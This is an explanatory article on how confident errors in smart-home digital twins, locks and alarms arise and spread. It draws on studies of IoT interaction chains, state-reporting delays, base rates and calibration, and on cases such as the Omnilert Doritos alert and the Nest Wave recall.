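The researchers designed the apartments themselves, so the 43% figure isn't an estimate for real homes. Their comparison of two ways to find the conflicts is more informative. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, identified 42 of the 88 rules from the text alone, and 70 when it also had a map of the devices and what each one affects. A newer model would probably do better with the text alone, but it still couldn't tell which plug powers the camera unless someone had written that down.

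One smart-home app's action can set off another's trigger, either through something physical, such as temperature or light, or through a shared setting. In *On the Safety of IoT Device Physical Interaction Control*, Ding and Hu (2018) looked for these chains in 185 official apps for Samsung's SmartThings platform, years before language models ran homes. They extracted triggers and actions from 135 of the apps and found 162 chains. Their scoring method flagged 48 as risky, and a manual check confirmed 37.

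In 2018, Ding and Hu worked out possible physical links from the apps' code and descriptions. Ding, Hu and Cheng (2021), in *IOTSAFE*, later switched real devices on and off to see which links existed. In a three-room apartment with 33 devices and 21 apps, the earlier method predicted 130 physical links, but the tests found only 39. Many of the predicted links were absent for simple reasons, such as a heater being in a different room from the temperature sensor. The chain with the highest risk score in 2018 ran from a heater to a smoke or carbon monoxide detector, but in the 2021 tests the heater didn't affect the smoke sensor.

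The earlier method had also missed 17 of the 39 real links. A coffee machine affected a humidity sensor, a television affected a light sensor, and a robot vacuum set off a motion sensor. A list of links drawn up from software can therefore include many false links and still omit a real one that could unlock a door.

### When the reported state is wrong

The cases so far assume that the twin's record matches what its devices are doing. *SimVerity* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption by running the same commands in SimuHome, the home simulator described earlier, and on real lights in a lived-in home that uses Home Assistant. A camera monitored the lights. The researchers counted its evidence only after confirming that it could distinguish on from off in the current lighting, and they discarded two early sessions, at dusk and at midday, when it couldn't.

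The simulator passed all 240 light trials. In the real home, the result depended on what the researchers checked and when:

| Check in the real home | Failures in 240 trials |
|---|---|
| State when the command returned as complete | 240 |
| Reported state after a short set delay | 20 |
| Light seen by the camera after a short set delay | 42 |
| Light after it had settled | 0 |

The first check always failed, apparently because the command returned before the state had updated. All 42 failures on camera were in trials that turned a light off, and each lasted less than a second. In an earlier pilot with a single light, five trials checked it a tenth of a second after the "off" command. The software usually reported the light as off, but the camera showed it still on in all five. The pattern was the same when an AI agent chose its own commands. Of its 32 trials, 12 failed the camera check,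 4 failed the reported-state check and none failed once the light had settled.

A person waiting for a lamp to go out would hardly notice the delay, but it matters if another rule reads the lamp's state in the meantime. Zhan and colleagues tested such a connection by having a door sensor switch a lamp on or off, this time comparing the real devices with virtual ones in the same software. In 132 trials that the virtual devices had passed, the real lamp's reported state was wrong 53 times at the moment of the check, and the camera recorded the wrong light 38 times, although the lamp always settled into the correct state.

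These failures were regular enough to predict. The researchers used earlier trials to estimate the risk for each kind of check, command and connection, and finalized the estimates before the door-sensor trials began. In all 11 sessions, the estimates were better than a baseline that ignored the kind of check and command. But in seven of the eight sessions with controlled lighting, a simple table of each device's past delays was better than the estimates.

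Other errors lasted much longer. When somebody switched on a television without using the home system, its reported state stayed "off" in every test. In the two cases the researchers could time well, the error lasted at least about 160 seconds. A command to turn the television on sometimes failed at first but worked on a later try, and a successful command also corrected the reported state. In the sleeping household, a television wrongly reported as off would be one more sign that nobody was home.

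The front-door sensor had a different fault. The researchers opened and closed a door contact 20 times, which should have produced 40 state changes, but the system recorded 85. They tested and ruled out two possible explanations. A rule that toggles the hall light each time the door opens could run twice for one visitor and leave the light unchanged. Operating one device also disturbed another device's reports in 16 of 90 trials that the simulator had passed.

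Repeating a command can make a wrong record worse. *PAIR* (2026), a system that lets household robots work with smart devices, instructs its agent not to treat a finished subtask as proof of success. If the robot presses a power button, detects no change and presses again, it may switch the device back off. The agent has to look again or query the device before pressing again.

Zeng and Du point out that homes increasingly combine several platforms, each with only a partial view of the devices, and that these platforms may send conflicting commands. If one platform lists the television as off and another lists it as on, a rule can produce different results depending on which platform runs it.

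### A second simulator and two other sites

A second simulator can miss the first one's mistakes. Zhan and colleagues replayed 160 of the light trials in another simulator, S5-HES. It runs in steps of a tenth of a second, which is too coarse to test the 40 trials with the shortest delay. Its results matched SimuHome's in all of the other 120, including 21 in which the camera had detected the wrong light.

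Requiring both simulators to agree reduced the share of passed trials that failed the camera check from 18.75% to 17.5%. That small improvement came entirely from excluding the 40 trials that the second simulator couldn't evaluate. Neither simulator modelled the delay in the real light, so their agreement added no evidence about it.

Results were much better at two other sites, an office and a second home, both with devices from other vendors. In 200 trials with relays and lamps, none of the simulator's passes proved false for the reported or settled state. The software at both sites recorded a new state only after the device had confirmed it, so the record couldn't change before the device did. On another connection in the second home, the software didn't wait for confirmation, and it reported new states 50 to 500 milliseconds early.

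The cameras at these sites couldn't capture events shorter than a second, so Zhan and colleagues didn't repeat the check that had failed 42 times in the first home. They tested only lights and harmless substitutes for riskier devices, and most of their evidence comes from one home. They showed that a device's reported state can differ from its physical state for a fraction of a second or for minutes, depending on how the software handles confirmation. How often this happens in other homes is still unknown, and a heater on a smart plug may behave differently from a lamp.

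### From one module to the next

Inside a larger twin, a wrong value can pass through several calculations before it reaches a device. Najafi and Mirzaei (2026), in *Optimal Sequential Decision-Making for Error Propagation Mitigation in Digital Twins*, studied a simulated twin with six modules: an actuator, a physical process, two sensors, a step that combines the sensors, and a performance indicator. Each module's output is the next one's input. The combining step uses a weighted average:

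combined value = 0.6 × sensor A + 0.4 × sensor B

Suppose the two sensors are in a bedroom where the true temperature is 17°C, and a rule turns on the heating below 18°C. If sensor A reads 2°C too high, the combined value is 18.2°C, and the heating stays off. Averaging reduced the error from 2°C to 1.2°C, but the remaining error was still large enough to cause the wrong decision. The heating receives only "off", with no information about the disagreement between the sensors.

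To detect such faults, the twin compares each module's predictions with signals from the physical system. A classifier then labels the differences as normal or as signs of a noisy sensor, a change in the physical process, or drift. It recognised 99.6% of drift and 80% of process changes, but only 21% of noisy-sensor periods. It labelled the other 79% as normal, because noise scatters the readings more without changing their average much.

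A "normal" label from this classifier is therefore weak evidence. If a normal state and a noisy sensor are equally likely beforehand, the label raises the probability of a normal state only from 50% to 56%, since 0.995 / (0.995 + 0.79) = 0.56. A twin that stores only the label "normal" omits the 44% probability that the sensor is noisy.

Najafi and Mirzaei compared several ways to decide when to intervene. The possible repairs included giving a noisy sensor less weight and subtracting an estimated bias.

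| Approach | Time in normal operation | Delay before repairing a noisy sensor | Time spent on the wrong action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always know the true state | 99.5% | 0.02 s | 0% |
| Keep a probability for every state | 94.0% | 0.34 s | 8.7% |
| Act after two matching labels | 87.2% | 0.58 s | 21.4% |
| Rank repairs with a scoring formula | 81.2% | 1.04 s | 63.7% |
| Never intervene | 52.5% | – | – |

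The approach that kept probabilities did well even though the classifier missed most of the noise. When it couldn't tell a noisy sensor from a normal state, it usually waited, which was right most of the time. Its overall score in the study was about 5.5 points below the perfect-knowledge baseline, and the scoring formula was another 21 points lower. In this twin, how the system used uncertain labels mattered more than the quality of the labels.

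Simulated faults come and go within seconds, whereas household faults can last for weeks, and some repairs, such as replacing a sensor, need a person. The researchers also chose the repairs' success rates themselves. The ranking changed little when they varied those rates and the rewards, but they didn't test it in a home.

### One model in many homes

An error can also appear in many homes at once without passing between them. A camera service usually runs the same model for all its customers. If the model mistakes a snow-covered bush for a person, it may make the same mistake at every home with a similar bush on the same snowy morning. An update that makes the model slightly worse at recognising sleeping people reaches every home that uses the model.

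The average error rate doesn't show whether errors happen in a few homes at a time or in all of them at once. Suppose 10,000 homes use a model that wrongly reports a person on one night in 1,000. If the mistakes are independent, about 10 homes have a false report on a typical night, and the number rarely exceeds 20. If the same conditions cause the mistake in every home, there could be no false reports for 999 nights and 10,000 on the next, which is also an average of 10 a night.

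Real homes lie somewhere between these extremes. If N is the number of homes, p the error rate and ρ the correlation between errors in any two homes, the standard deviation of the nightly number is

√( N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1) × ρ] )

Suppose 10,000 homes use the same alarm model, and each has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm on any given night. The average is then 10 false alarms a night. If errors in different homes are uncorrelated, the standard deviation is about 3. A correlation of just 0.01 between homes raises it to about 32, so an alarm company with enough staff for 20 false calls a night would sometimes receive far more. Testing the model in one home at a time wouldn't reveal the problem, because the correlation doesn't change each home's error rate.

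A second camera is also less useful as a check when it runs the same model as the first. If two models err independently, each in 1% of cases, both are wrong in only 0.01%. But a second camera with the same model and a similar view of the porch will often repeat the first one's mistake, much as S5-HES repeated SimuHome's.

Differences between homes limit how widely an error repeats. Two households may install the same pair of apps, creating the same possible link between a heater and a window, but tests by Ding and colleagues showed that the link may exist in one layout and not in another. Similarly, the snow-covered bush causes an error only in homes where it is in the camera's view. Sharing a model also helps with repairs, since one correction can reach all 10,000 homes.

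### When slow air absorbs mistakes

Wrong decisions don't always do noticeable harm, even when a twin acts on them directly. In *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing of a Closed-Loop Smart-Building Digital Twin*, Saad Saoud (2026) simulated a building with 20 zones for 30 days. Every 15 minutes, a controller decided whether to increase the ventilation in each zone, based on whether carbon dioxide (CO₂) had reached 1,000 parts per million (ppm). One controller knew the true CO₂ level, and the others relied on sensors with noise, drift and missing readings.

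| Result | True CO₂ level | Raw sensor | Smoothed sensor | No extra ventilation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions that differed from the first controller's | – | 2.59% | 6.31% | 41.28% |
| Time above 1,000 ppm | 41.27% | 41.26% | 41.19% | 48.23% |
| Average CO₂ (ppm) | 1,037 | 1,037 | 1,040 | 1,416 |
| Comfort score (out of 100) | 84.34 | 84.34 | 84.23 | 73.29 |

The raw sensor changed about one decision in 39, but the air was practically the same. When Saad Saoud made the drift eight times as strong, 7.00% of decisions differed, energy use rose by about 0.3%, and the comfort score fell by less than 0.1 points. He then tested three sensor-based controllers under 16 combinations of drift and missing data. In all 48 cases, the differences in decisions and conditions stayed within limits he had set in advance, including 10% of decisions and one comfort point.

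Smoothing the readings made the decisions worse, even though engineers add filters to make systems more reliable. The smoothed controller used the median of the last three readings, so it reacted late whenever CO₂ crossed 1,000 ppm. The effect on the air was again tiny.

The main protection was the slowness of the air. In the simulation, CO₂ moves towards a target level that depends on the number of people and the ventilation. Leaving out random noise, the level changes in each 15-minute step according to

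new level = old level + 0.28 × (target − old level)

where 0.28 comes from 1 − exp(−15/45), because the simulated air has a time constant of 45 minutes. Suppose the target is 1,320 ppm with normal ventilation and 920 ppm with extra ventilation. If the controller wrongly leaves out the extra ventilation for one step, the level ends up about 113 ppm higher than it should be, instead of the full 400 ppm. After another hour of correct decisions, the difference is only 30 ppm.

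The mistakes also tended to cancel out. With the raw sensor, the controller ventilated unnecessarily in 1.31% of decisions and failed to ventilate in 1.29%. Many of these mistakes probably occurred when CO₂ was close to 1,000 ppm, where either choice does little harm. The time spent above 1,000 ppm was also insensitive to errors, because the extra ventilation reduced it by only seven percentage points even with perfect information. The average CO₂ level is more convincing evidence that the mistakes did little harm. Ventilation lowered it by 379 ppm, and the controller achieved almost all of that reduction with the raw sensor.

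Saad Saoud didn't fit the simulation to a real building. He also points out two conditions that could remove the protection. The first is a lasting bias. His simulated drift was as likely to go up as down, so it produced both kinds of mistake. If a sensor always reads 200 ppm too low, the extra ventilation starts at a true level of 1,200 ppm, and the errors no longer cancel out. If it reads 400 ppm too low, the room in the example never gets extra ventilation, because its CO₂ levels off at 1,320 ppm and the sensor shows 920. He proposed testing such biases next.

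The second is a faster physical process. If the time constant were one minute instead of 45, a single wrong decision would have almost its full effect within the 15-minute step. Saad Saoud used only the 45-minute value, so the results don't show how quickly the protection weakens between one and 45 minutes.

Temperature changes slowly too. *TAPFixer* (2024), a paper on repairing faulty home automations, states that a thermostat takes 15 to 20 minutes to change a room's temperature by 1°C. If the sleeping household's system wrongly turned down the heating and corrected itself within a few minutes, the resident would probably never notice. But in that chain nothing contradicts "nobody home" until 3 a.m., so the bedroom can cool for hours. If it loses 3°C, reheating it takes 45 minutes to an hour.

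Lingering heat and infrequent sensor reports can also delay a correction. Ding and colleagues found that a room could keep warming after its heater had switched off at 82°F (28°C), reach 85°F (29°C) and stay there for about half an hour. Two home sensors they describe report the temperature only every eight minutes to an hour, so a digital twin may register the overshoot late.

The lock and the siren in the same chain have no comparable delay. A controller that corrects a ventilation mistake after 15 minutes has let through a little stale air, but a siren that sounds by mistake wakes the household within a second.

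## Why errors cost more at locks and alarms

The owner of a door camera can often catch a wrong answer that appears only on a screen. If the app shows "resident at the door" next to a picture of a stranger, the owner can notice the mistake and leave the door shut. If the same answer goes straight to the lock, the door unlocks almost at once, before anyone has checked the answer, and locking it again can't remove a stranger who has already walked in.

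A simple formula shows how much this can matter. Let e be the probability of a wrong answer, q the probability that somebody catches it before it takes effect, r the share of the harm that a later correction repairs, and H the full harm. Then

expected harm = e × (1 − q) × (1 − r) × H

As an invented example, suppose the owner catches nine in ten wrong captions and a correction repairs nine tenths of the harm from the rest, so only 1% of the expected harm (e × H) remains. At a lock where no errors are caught and no harm is repaired (q and r are both zero), all of it remains, so the same model with the same error rate does 100 times as much harm. Heating would fall in between, because nobody checks the command to turn it down, but most of the harm disappears when the room warms up again.

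### Reversing a command and reversing the harm

If a smart lock opens by mistake for five seconds while the porch is empty, locking it again undoes the mistake. But a lock that uses face recognition opens only when somebody is standing in front of it, so a stranger whom the model mistakes for a resident can walk in immediately. If the system corrects itself ten seconds later, it may lock the intruder inside with the household.

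Silencing the siren may not end a false alarm. If the system has already alerted a security company or the police, the owner has to stop them as well. A cancellation works only if everyone who received the alarm notices it in time.

Google's camera automations can take a minute or so to start. A delay like this improves safety only if the system uses it to ask a person or check another sensor.

### Two ways for a lock to be wrong

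A lock's false acceptance rate is the share of unauthorised attempts that open it, and its false refusal rate is the share of authorised attempts that fail to open it. Raising the action threshold reduces false acceptances but causes more false refusals.

The two example locks from earlier had the same false refusal rate, 11%, but model A's false acceptance rate was zero and model B's was 20%. A stranger who tries model B's lock has a one-in-five chance of getting in, but an owner who knows only that 2.4% of its openings were mistakes might think it is fairly safe.

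Strangers can also try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability f and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a face-recognition lock wrongly accepts strangers on 1% of attempts, and each attempt is independent, a stranger has a 9.6% chance of getting in within ten attempts and a 50% chance within 69. Real attempts aren't independent, because a model will probably produce similar results for the same face. A stranger who resembles a resident might get in nearly every time, even if most strangers never do.

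The harm from a false refusal depends on the circumstances. In the earlier example, it was 1 because a refused resident could use a key. It is much greater if the resident is a child without a key on a winter night, and greater still if somebody inside is trying to escape a fire. If the harm from a refusal is 9,900 and the harm from letting in a stranger is still 99, the threshold falls from 99% to about 1%, so no fixed threshold can suit both a quiet afternoon and a fire.

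### Faces and phones as keys

A face-recognition lock compares each visitor with every face it has stored. If each comparison has the same small chance of a false match, the formula for repeated attempts applies, with n as the number of stored faces. If that chance is 0.1%, a lock that stores two residents' faces will let a stranger in 0.2% of the time. If the owner adds grandparents, a cleaner and neighbours, bringing the total to ten, the figure rises to 1.0%. The error rate for a single comparison therefore understates the risk for a household with many stored faces.

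The best-known story about such a system is a false refusal. In 2018, the business news site PYMNTS reported that B.J. May's Nest Hello, a video doorbell with face recognition, had locked him out of his house because he was wearing a Batman T-shirt. The system was set to lock the door when it detected an unfamiliar face. May got in with his PIN and phone, and he kept the system because it allowed him to let his children in when he was away.

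The story is plausible but weak as evidence, because the article relies on May's account and includes no comment from Nest or record of what the software detected. It also doesn't give the confidence of the match, so it's unclear whether the software was confident in its mistake. The story does show that a false refusal causes little harm when the owner has another way in.

Other locks open when a resident's phone comes near. A lock that only detects the phone's radio signal may not be able to distinguish a phone on the porch from one in the hallway behind the door. Researchers have therefore designed systems in which two devices record features of their surroundings, such as sound, light, air pressure or nearby Wi-Fi networks. If the recordings are similar enough, the system treats the devices as being in the same place.

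Fomichev, Maass and colleagues (2019), in *Perils of Zero-Interaction Security in the Internet of Things*, rebuilt five of these schemes and tested them in cars and offices. The equal error rate, which is the error rate at the setting where false acceptances and false refusals are equally common, ranged from 0.6% to 52.8%.

The scheme with the lowest equal error rate compares background sound, and a version of it was already in a commercial product. Its error rate was 0.6% when telling apart devices in two cars, 9.8% in three offices over a week, and 15.7% in offices where people also carried phones, watches and laptops. Settings that worked best in one place often worked noticeably worse in another.

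The example door shows what these rates could mean. With 900 residents and 100 strangers, and costs of 1 and 99, an equal error rate of x gives a total cost of

(100 × x × 99) + (900 × x × 1) = 10,800 × x

The scheme's cost is about 65 at a rate of 0.6% and about 1,058 at 9.8%. An ordinary lock and key cost 900 in the same example, so the scheme would be much better than a key at the lower rate but worse at the higher one.

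A designer would probably choose a stricter setting for a front door, which would let in fewer strangers but also refuse more residents. Fomichev and colleagues also deliberately made the test hard by keeping the unauthorised devices close by the whole time, including at night, when there is little sound to distinguish one room from another. A neighbour's phone on the other side of a wall is in much the same position.

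### What a lock does when the power fails

Designers have to decide what an electric lock does when it loses power, and many owners don't learn which option they have until a power cut locks them out. As PYMNTS explains, a fail-safe lock needs electricity to stay locked, so it opens when the power fails. A fail-secure lock needs electricity to open, so it stays locked.

A fail-safe front door unlocks when the power fails, so anyone can get in, including a burglar who caused the power cut. A fail-secure door stays locked, which can trap people in a fire unless they can open it from the inside without power.

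A mechanical way out solves this only if it works. Android Authority's *I have a new smart home fear* (2026) describes its writer's stay in a rented property where the lock's motor lost its grip on the bolt. The PIN and the catch on the inside of the door both stopped working. The owner took more than 24 hours to fix the problem. The guests were on the ground floor and could leave another way, but in a high-rise flat they might have had no other exit.

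People also need to know that a manual release exists. PYMNTS describes a man in Cleveland who was trapped for about 14 hours in his 2006 Cadillac after its electrical system failed. The car had a manual door release on the floor beside each seat, but he only learned about it days later from the owner's manual, which he kept in the house.

These were mechanical and electrical faults, not mistakes by a model. Fail-safe and fail-secure designs don't protect against a confident error, because the lock has power and is working normally. The lock's default state would matter only if the system also treated uncertainty as a failure.

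### A good detector with 73 false alarms a year

Alarms have a further problem, because the events they are meant to detect are rare. The base rate is how often an event happens among all the cases a model judges. Suppose a home alarm judges 200 events a day, such as a passing car, a cat on a windowsill or a resident coming home late. That makes 73,000 a year. The detector catches 95% of break-ins and wrongly flags only 0.1% of other events. If the house has one break-in in 50 years, the expected results over that time are as follows:

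| Type of event | Events in 50 years | Alarms in 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in | 1 | 0.95 |
| Anything else | 3,649,999 | 3,650 |

The owner gets about 73 false alarms a year, or one every five days. The share of alarms that are real is

0.95 / (0.95 + 3,650) = 0.026%

or about one in 3,843. The detector's accuracy is still 99.9%.

The model's confidence can be just as misleading as its accuracy. Developers often train a detector on equal numbers of break-ins and other events, because a realistic sample would contain almost no break-ins to learn from. In such a balanced collection, the share of alarms that are real is

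0.95 / (0.95 + 0.001) = 99.9%

If the model learned this perfectly, its confidence would be 99.9% each time it raised the alarm, and it would be well calibrated in a test on similar balanced data. In the house, only 0.026% of those alarms would be for real break-ins.

An alarm is 950 times as likely during a break-in as during any other event (0.95 / 0.001 = 950), so it multiplies the odds of a break-in by 950 in both the balanced data and the house. In the balanced data, the odds start at 1 to 1 and rise to 950 to 1. In the house, they start at 1 to 3,649,999 and rise only to about 1 to 3,842, because break-ins are far rarer there.

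Improving the detector raises the share of real alarms less than using it where break-ins are more common. For half of its alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in 3.8 million other events, and for 99% to be real, only about one in 380 million. In a shop with one break-in a month and the same number of other events, 13.5% of the same detector's alarms would be real.

The detector's usefulness depends on what an alarm does. If missing a break-in is 10,000 times as bad as sending a false notification to the owner's phone, the notification is worth sending even when the odds of a break-in are 1 to 3,842. An unnecessary siren or police visit is much worse than a false notification, so the same detector output may not justify either.

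### The alert at Kenwood High School

Gun detectors in schools also look for something rare among a huge number of harmless events. On 20 October 2025, a detector made by Omnilert, a Virginia company, flagged Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, who was waiting for a lift home after football practice. He had been eating a bag of Doritos. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the official timeline:

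| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sent an alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a facilitator with the county police reviewed the alert and cancelled it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrived, responding to a report of a person with a weapon |

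According to the students' lawsuit, as reported in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026), at least six police cars pulled up and eight officers, several with guns drawn, ran towards Allen and his three friends. The officers ordered the boys to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them. They hadn't seen the cancellation. One officer told the boys that running away "would have been a real problem".

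The lawsuit alleges that the software gave a 90% probability that a gun was present, according to *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026). Omnilert's monitoring staff review alerts above a set threshold before passing them on, and in this case they agreed with the software. A company spokesperson told The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, that the image "closely resembled a gun being held", and blamed the lighting, the colouring of the bag and the way Allen held it. Allen, who saw the image, said it looked like a bag of chips.

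The Banner reported that Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education later investigated and found that the software had responded to the position and angle of the student's hand, which held an object that stuck out slightly beyond the fingers, and not to the bag alone. This suggests that many other objects, held the same way, could cause the same mistake.

People, not the model, took the harmful step. Omnilert's alert was a picture on a screen, and the staff responsible for checking it correctly rejected it within two minutes. The principal then acted on the original picture. She had opened the video from a text message and enlarged the image, which the inspector general found could hide the cancellation message on a phone. She noticed the cancellation only after police had cleared the school grounds.

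Omnilert has maintained that its system worked as designed, by detecting a possible threat and passing it to people for review. That fairly describes the first two minutes, but this defense relies on human review as the safeguard, and Omnilert's own reviewers had approved the picture. The system also delivered the cancellation in a form that a worried principal could easily miss. The police said officers had "responded appropriately and proportionally" to the information they had.

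The students are suing Omnilert, the county, the school board, and individual school and police officials. They want damages and a court order barring the county and its schools from using such detectors until there are proper procedures for checking alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff. *Omnilert*, a page by the Lawyers' Committee, a civil-rights group that helps represent the students, gives the filing date as 17 November 2026. No court has yet ruled on their claims.

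### How many of the alerts were false?

The lawsuit also alleges that more than 99% of Omnilert's alerts in the county were false. As Matthews points out, the inspector general's figures don't quite support this. Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects its software flagged. Of the alerts it forwarded to the schools over two years, fewer than 1% required a call to the police, but some of the others involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look.

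These figures imply that fewer than 4 in 10,000 of the software's original detections required the police. That is close to the share of real alarms in the break-in example, although the two figures measure different things. The low rate also makes it hard to believe that the alleged 90% was a calibrated probability. If it were calibrated for these cameras, nine in ten alerts at that level would involve a real gun, which is possible only if such alerts were a tiny minority of those sent to the schools.

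The inspector general found no bias in the alert, reasoning that the software detects objects and doesn't use race or gender. Allen is Black, and his grandfather still believes that bias played a part and has asked whether the principal would have called the police about white students. The inspector general's reasoning doesn't fully settle whether the software is biased, because a model that never receives a person's race can still make more mistakes for some groups. Finding out would require comparing its error rates between groups.

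The nearby Charles County school district also uses Omnilert, but sends its alerts only to its security team. Jason Stoddard, who runs that team, told The Banner in 2025 that the district hadn't had any false positives. He also described contacting parents when the system flagged children with toy weapons, so he evidently counts those as correct detections. Sending alerts to fewer people wouldn't make the detector more accurate, but it would probably have prevented the police response at Kenwood, because the safety staff there had already cancelled the alert.

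On 7 November 2025, less than three weeks after the Kenwood alert, police searched Parkville High School, also in Baltimore County. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, links the search to Omnilert's system. Students waited in a supervised area, and officers found no weapon.

### A clarinet in Florida

On 9 December 2025, a gun detector from another company, ZeroEyes, put Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida, into lockdown after flagging a student's clarinet as a gun. According to the police report described in News 6's *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet, put a Seminole County* (2025), the camera showed a boy in camouflage and a tactical vest holding the clarinet like a shouldered rifle. He was wearing a costume for a themed dress-up day.

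ZeroEyes' trained employees review detections before the company sends an alert, so here too a person had agreed with the software. An officer was already searching classrooms when dispatchers looked more closely at the image and told him that the weapon might be a musical instrument. He found the student hiding with others in the band room, and the police took no further action.

Sam Alaimo, one of the company's founders, defended its decision in The Washington Post's *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun* (2025). "We don't think we made an error, nor does the school," he said. He argued that it was better to send the police than not, and that school and police leaders want an alert if there is even "a fraction of a doubt". The school district also concluded that the system had worked as intended.

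The threshold formula partly supports Alaimo's argument. If missing a gunman is 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary police response, the police should come once the probability of a gun reaches about 0.1%. But at that threshold, up to 999 of every 1,000 responses would be unnecessary, and each could bring armed officers into a school with frightened children. The argument holds only if those responses rarely cause serious harm.

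Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union criticised the human review, saying that reviewers who get a computer alert about a gun, with a warning that seconds may matter, will lean towards calling the object a weapon. Reviewers at both companies approved mistaken detections, which fits his explanation, but two cases can't show how often this happens. Reviewers also reject many detections, including most of those in Baltimore County.

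### Missed guns and a Wi-Fi detector

A stricter threshold would prevent some false alarms but could also miss real guns. In January 2025, a student shot and killed a classmate at Nashville's Antioch High School, which used Omnilert's detector. The Washington Post cites a CNN report that the gunman was too far from the cameras for the system to detect his weapon. Matthews reports that an injured student sued Omnilert in May 2026, alleging that the company hadn't properly disclosed how distance, lighting and camera placement limit the system. Omnilert also faces a separate lawsuit over an alert it raised.

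These systems do find real weapons. Carder (2026), in *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?*, mentions a district where a detector identified six real firearms. ZeroEyes told the Post that its product had detected more than 1,000 weapons in three years. Judging how good the detectors are also requires the number of false alarms and missed guns.

TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (November 2026) reported that Hempfield Area High School had switched off a detector it was testing after the system repeatedly mistook binders, metal water bottles and battery packs for weapons. The detector, CurvePoint's Wi-AI, looks for concealed weapons by measuring how people and objects change Wi-Fi signals.

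The school had hoped for 95% accuracy, but its superintendent said the system was "not near 95%". CurvePoint's chief executive replied that Hempfield was a test site, not a working deployment, and blamed "environmental challenges" for the unreliable results. The school found the problem during the trial, before relying on the system, and will get its money back.

Even 95% accuracy would have been far too low for a detector that screens everyone. If 1,500 students arrive one morning without weapons and the detector correctly clears 95% of them, it wrongly flags the other 75.

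### A smoke alarm that movement could silence

An error that keeps an alarm quiet can be worse than one that sets it off. The Nest Protect, a connected smoke and carbon monoxide alarm, had a feature called Nest Wave that let people silence some alerts by waving an arm near the device. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission warned in *Nest Labs Recalls to Repair Nest Protect Smoke CO Alarms* (2014) that activity near the device during a fire could prevent the alarm from sounding immediately. The recall covered about 440,000 units.

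The mistake was a kind of false acceptance, in which the device treated ordinary movement as a command to stay silent. It was most likely when the alarm mattered most, because people move around a lot when they discover a fire. A test in which someone stood still and either waved or didn't could easily have missed it.

According to AP's *Nest recalling 440K smoke alarms for safety risk* (2014), Nest had stopped selling the alarm the month before and offered an electronic update that switched the feature off. The company had received no reports of related incidents, injuries or property damage. Neither account includes a confidence figure for the gesture detector, so this may not strictly have been a confident error. But it shows that a device can make a dangerous mistake even when its siren and smoke sensor both work.

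### When people stop responding

Nest Wave met a need because people want a quick way to stop an unnecessary alarm. They may also start to ignore alarms if too many are unnecessary, which is known as alarm fatigue. The owner in the break-in example hears about 73 false alarms a year. Each one gives the owner more reason to expect the next to be false, and the owner cannot tell a real alarm from a false one by its sound.

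Ignoring the alarm may even seem reasonable. If each check takes two minutes, the owner spends nearly two and a half hours a year on false alarms, or about 122 hours over 50 years, to catch one likely break-in. Some people would accept that, but fewer would keep checking if many of the alarms came at 3 a.m.

Amanda Klinger of the Educator's School Safety Network warned in the Post that false reports from gun detectors could cause alarm fatigue. Her prediction is plausible, but the school cases don't show it happening. In Baltimore County, staff had received thousands of alerts over two years, yet the safety team still reviewed the one from Kenwood within two minutes, and the principal took it too seriously.

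If alarm fatigue sets in, it can cancel out much of the benefit of a good detector. The share of break-ins that get a response is the share the detector catches multiplied by the share of real alarms that people answer. Since people can't tell which alarms are real, an owner who checks one alarm in ten responds to only 9.5% of break-ins, even if the detector catches 95%. With a detector that catches just 60% but raises so few false alarms that the owner checks every one, the owner would respond to more than six times as many break-ins.

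## How to stop a confident error before it reaches the device

People who hear too many false alarms may stop responding to them, so it's better to stop a wrong decision before it sets off the siren. Engineers can correct the model's confidence, let the system decline to act, have it ask a person, check the proposed action, and build limits into the device. The earlier of these safeguards rely on the model's confidence, so they are weakest against confident errors.

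### Correcting the confidence figure

Recalibration adjusts a model's confidence to match its results. Temperature scaling, mentioned earlier, does this by dividing every score by the same number T before the softmax step:

pₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

If T is above 1, the gaps between scores shrink and the top probability falls. The door camera in the earlier example gave scores of 5.0 to "resident", 1.2 to "stranger" and 0.5 to "nobody", which made it 97% confident. Its confidence drops to 89% with T = 1.45 and to 80% with T = 2, but "resident" still has the highest probability.

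Engineers choose T using cases whose right answers they know. For their model of logistics workers' activities, Guo and colleagues tried 101 values between 0.5 and 3 on recordings of two people. They kept 1.45, the value with the lowest average loss (the −ln p penalty described earlier). If a model is often confidently wrong, the loss is lowest at a larger T.

Isotonic regression is a more flexible method. It compares the model's confidence with how often the model was right, then fits a curve that never slopes downwards. If answers given with 99% confidence were right 97.6% of the time, the method corrects 99% to about 97.6%.

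*When to Act* (Gaus, Ilg and Haeufle, 2026) tested both methods for a device that steadies the movements of people with tremor or poor coordination. The paper's model watches a person in a kitchen and predicts which of 21 actions, such as "pour" or "cut", comes next.

| Correction | Accuracy | Expected calibration error (ECE) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.2% | 0.403 |
| Temperature scaling | 40.2% | 0.071 |
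| Isotonic regression | 39.9% | 0.039 |

Before recalibration, the model's average confidence was about 80%, twice its accuracy. Recalibration removed most of that gap, but the model was still wrong about six times in ten.

The fault-diagnosis system in *From Sensors to Silicon* started out much more accurate. It chooses among 32 combinations of five possible causes, such as a failing sensor or an overheating processor, and gets about 92% of cases exactly right. Diagnoses with about 95% confidence were right about 91% of the time. Recalibration cut the system's ECE from 0.049 to 0.003, as reported earlier, but didn't make it more accurate, because recalibration doesn't change which diagnosis the system chooses. The paper describes some of its accuracy figures as provisional.

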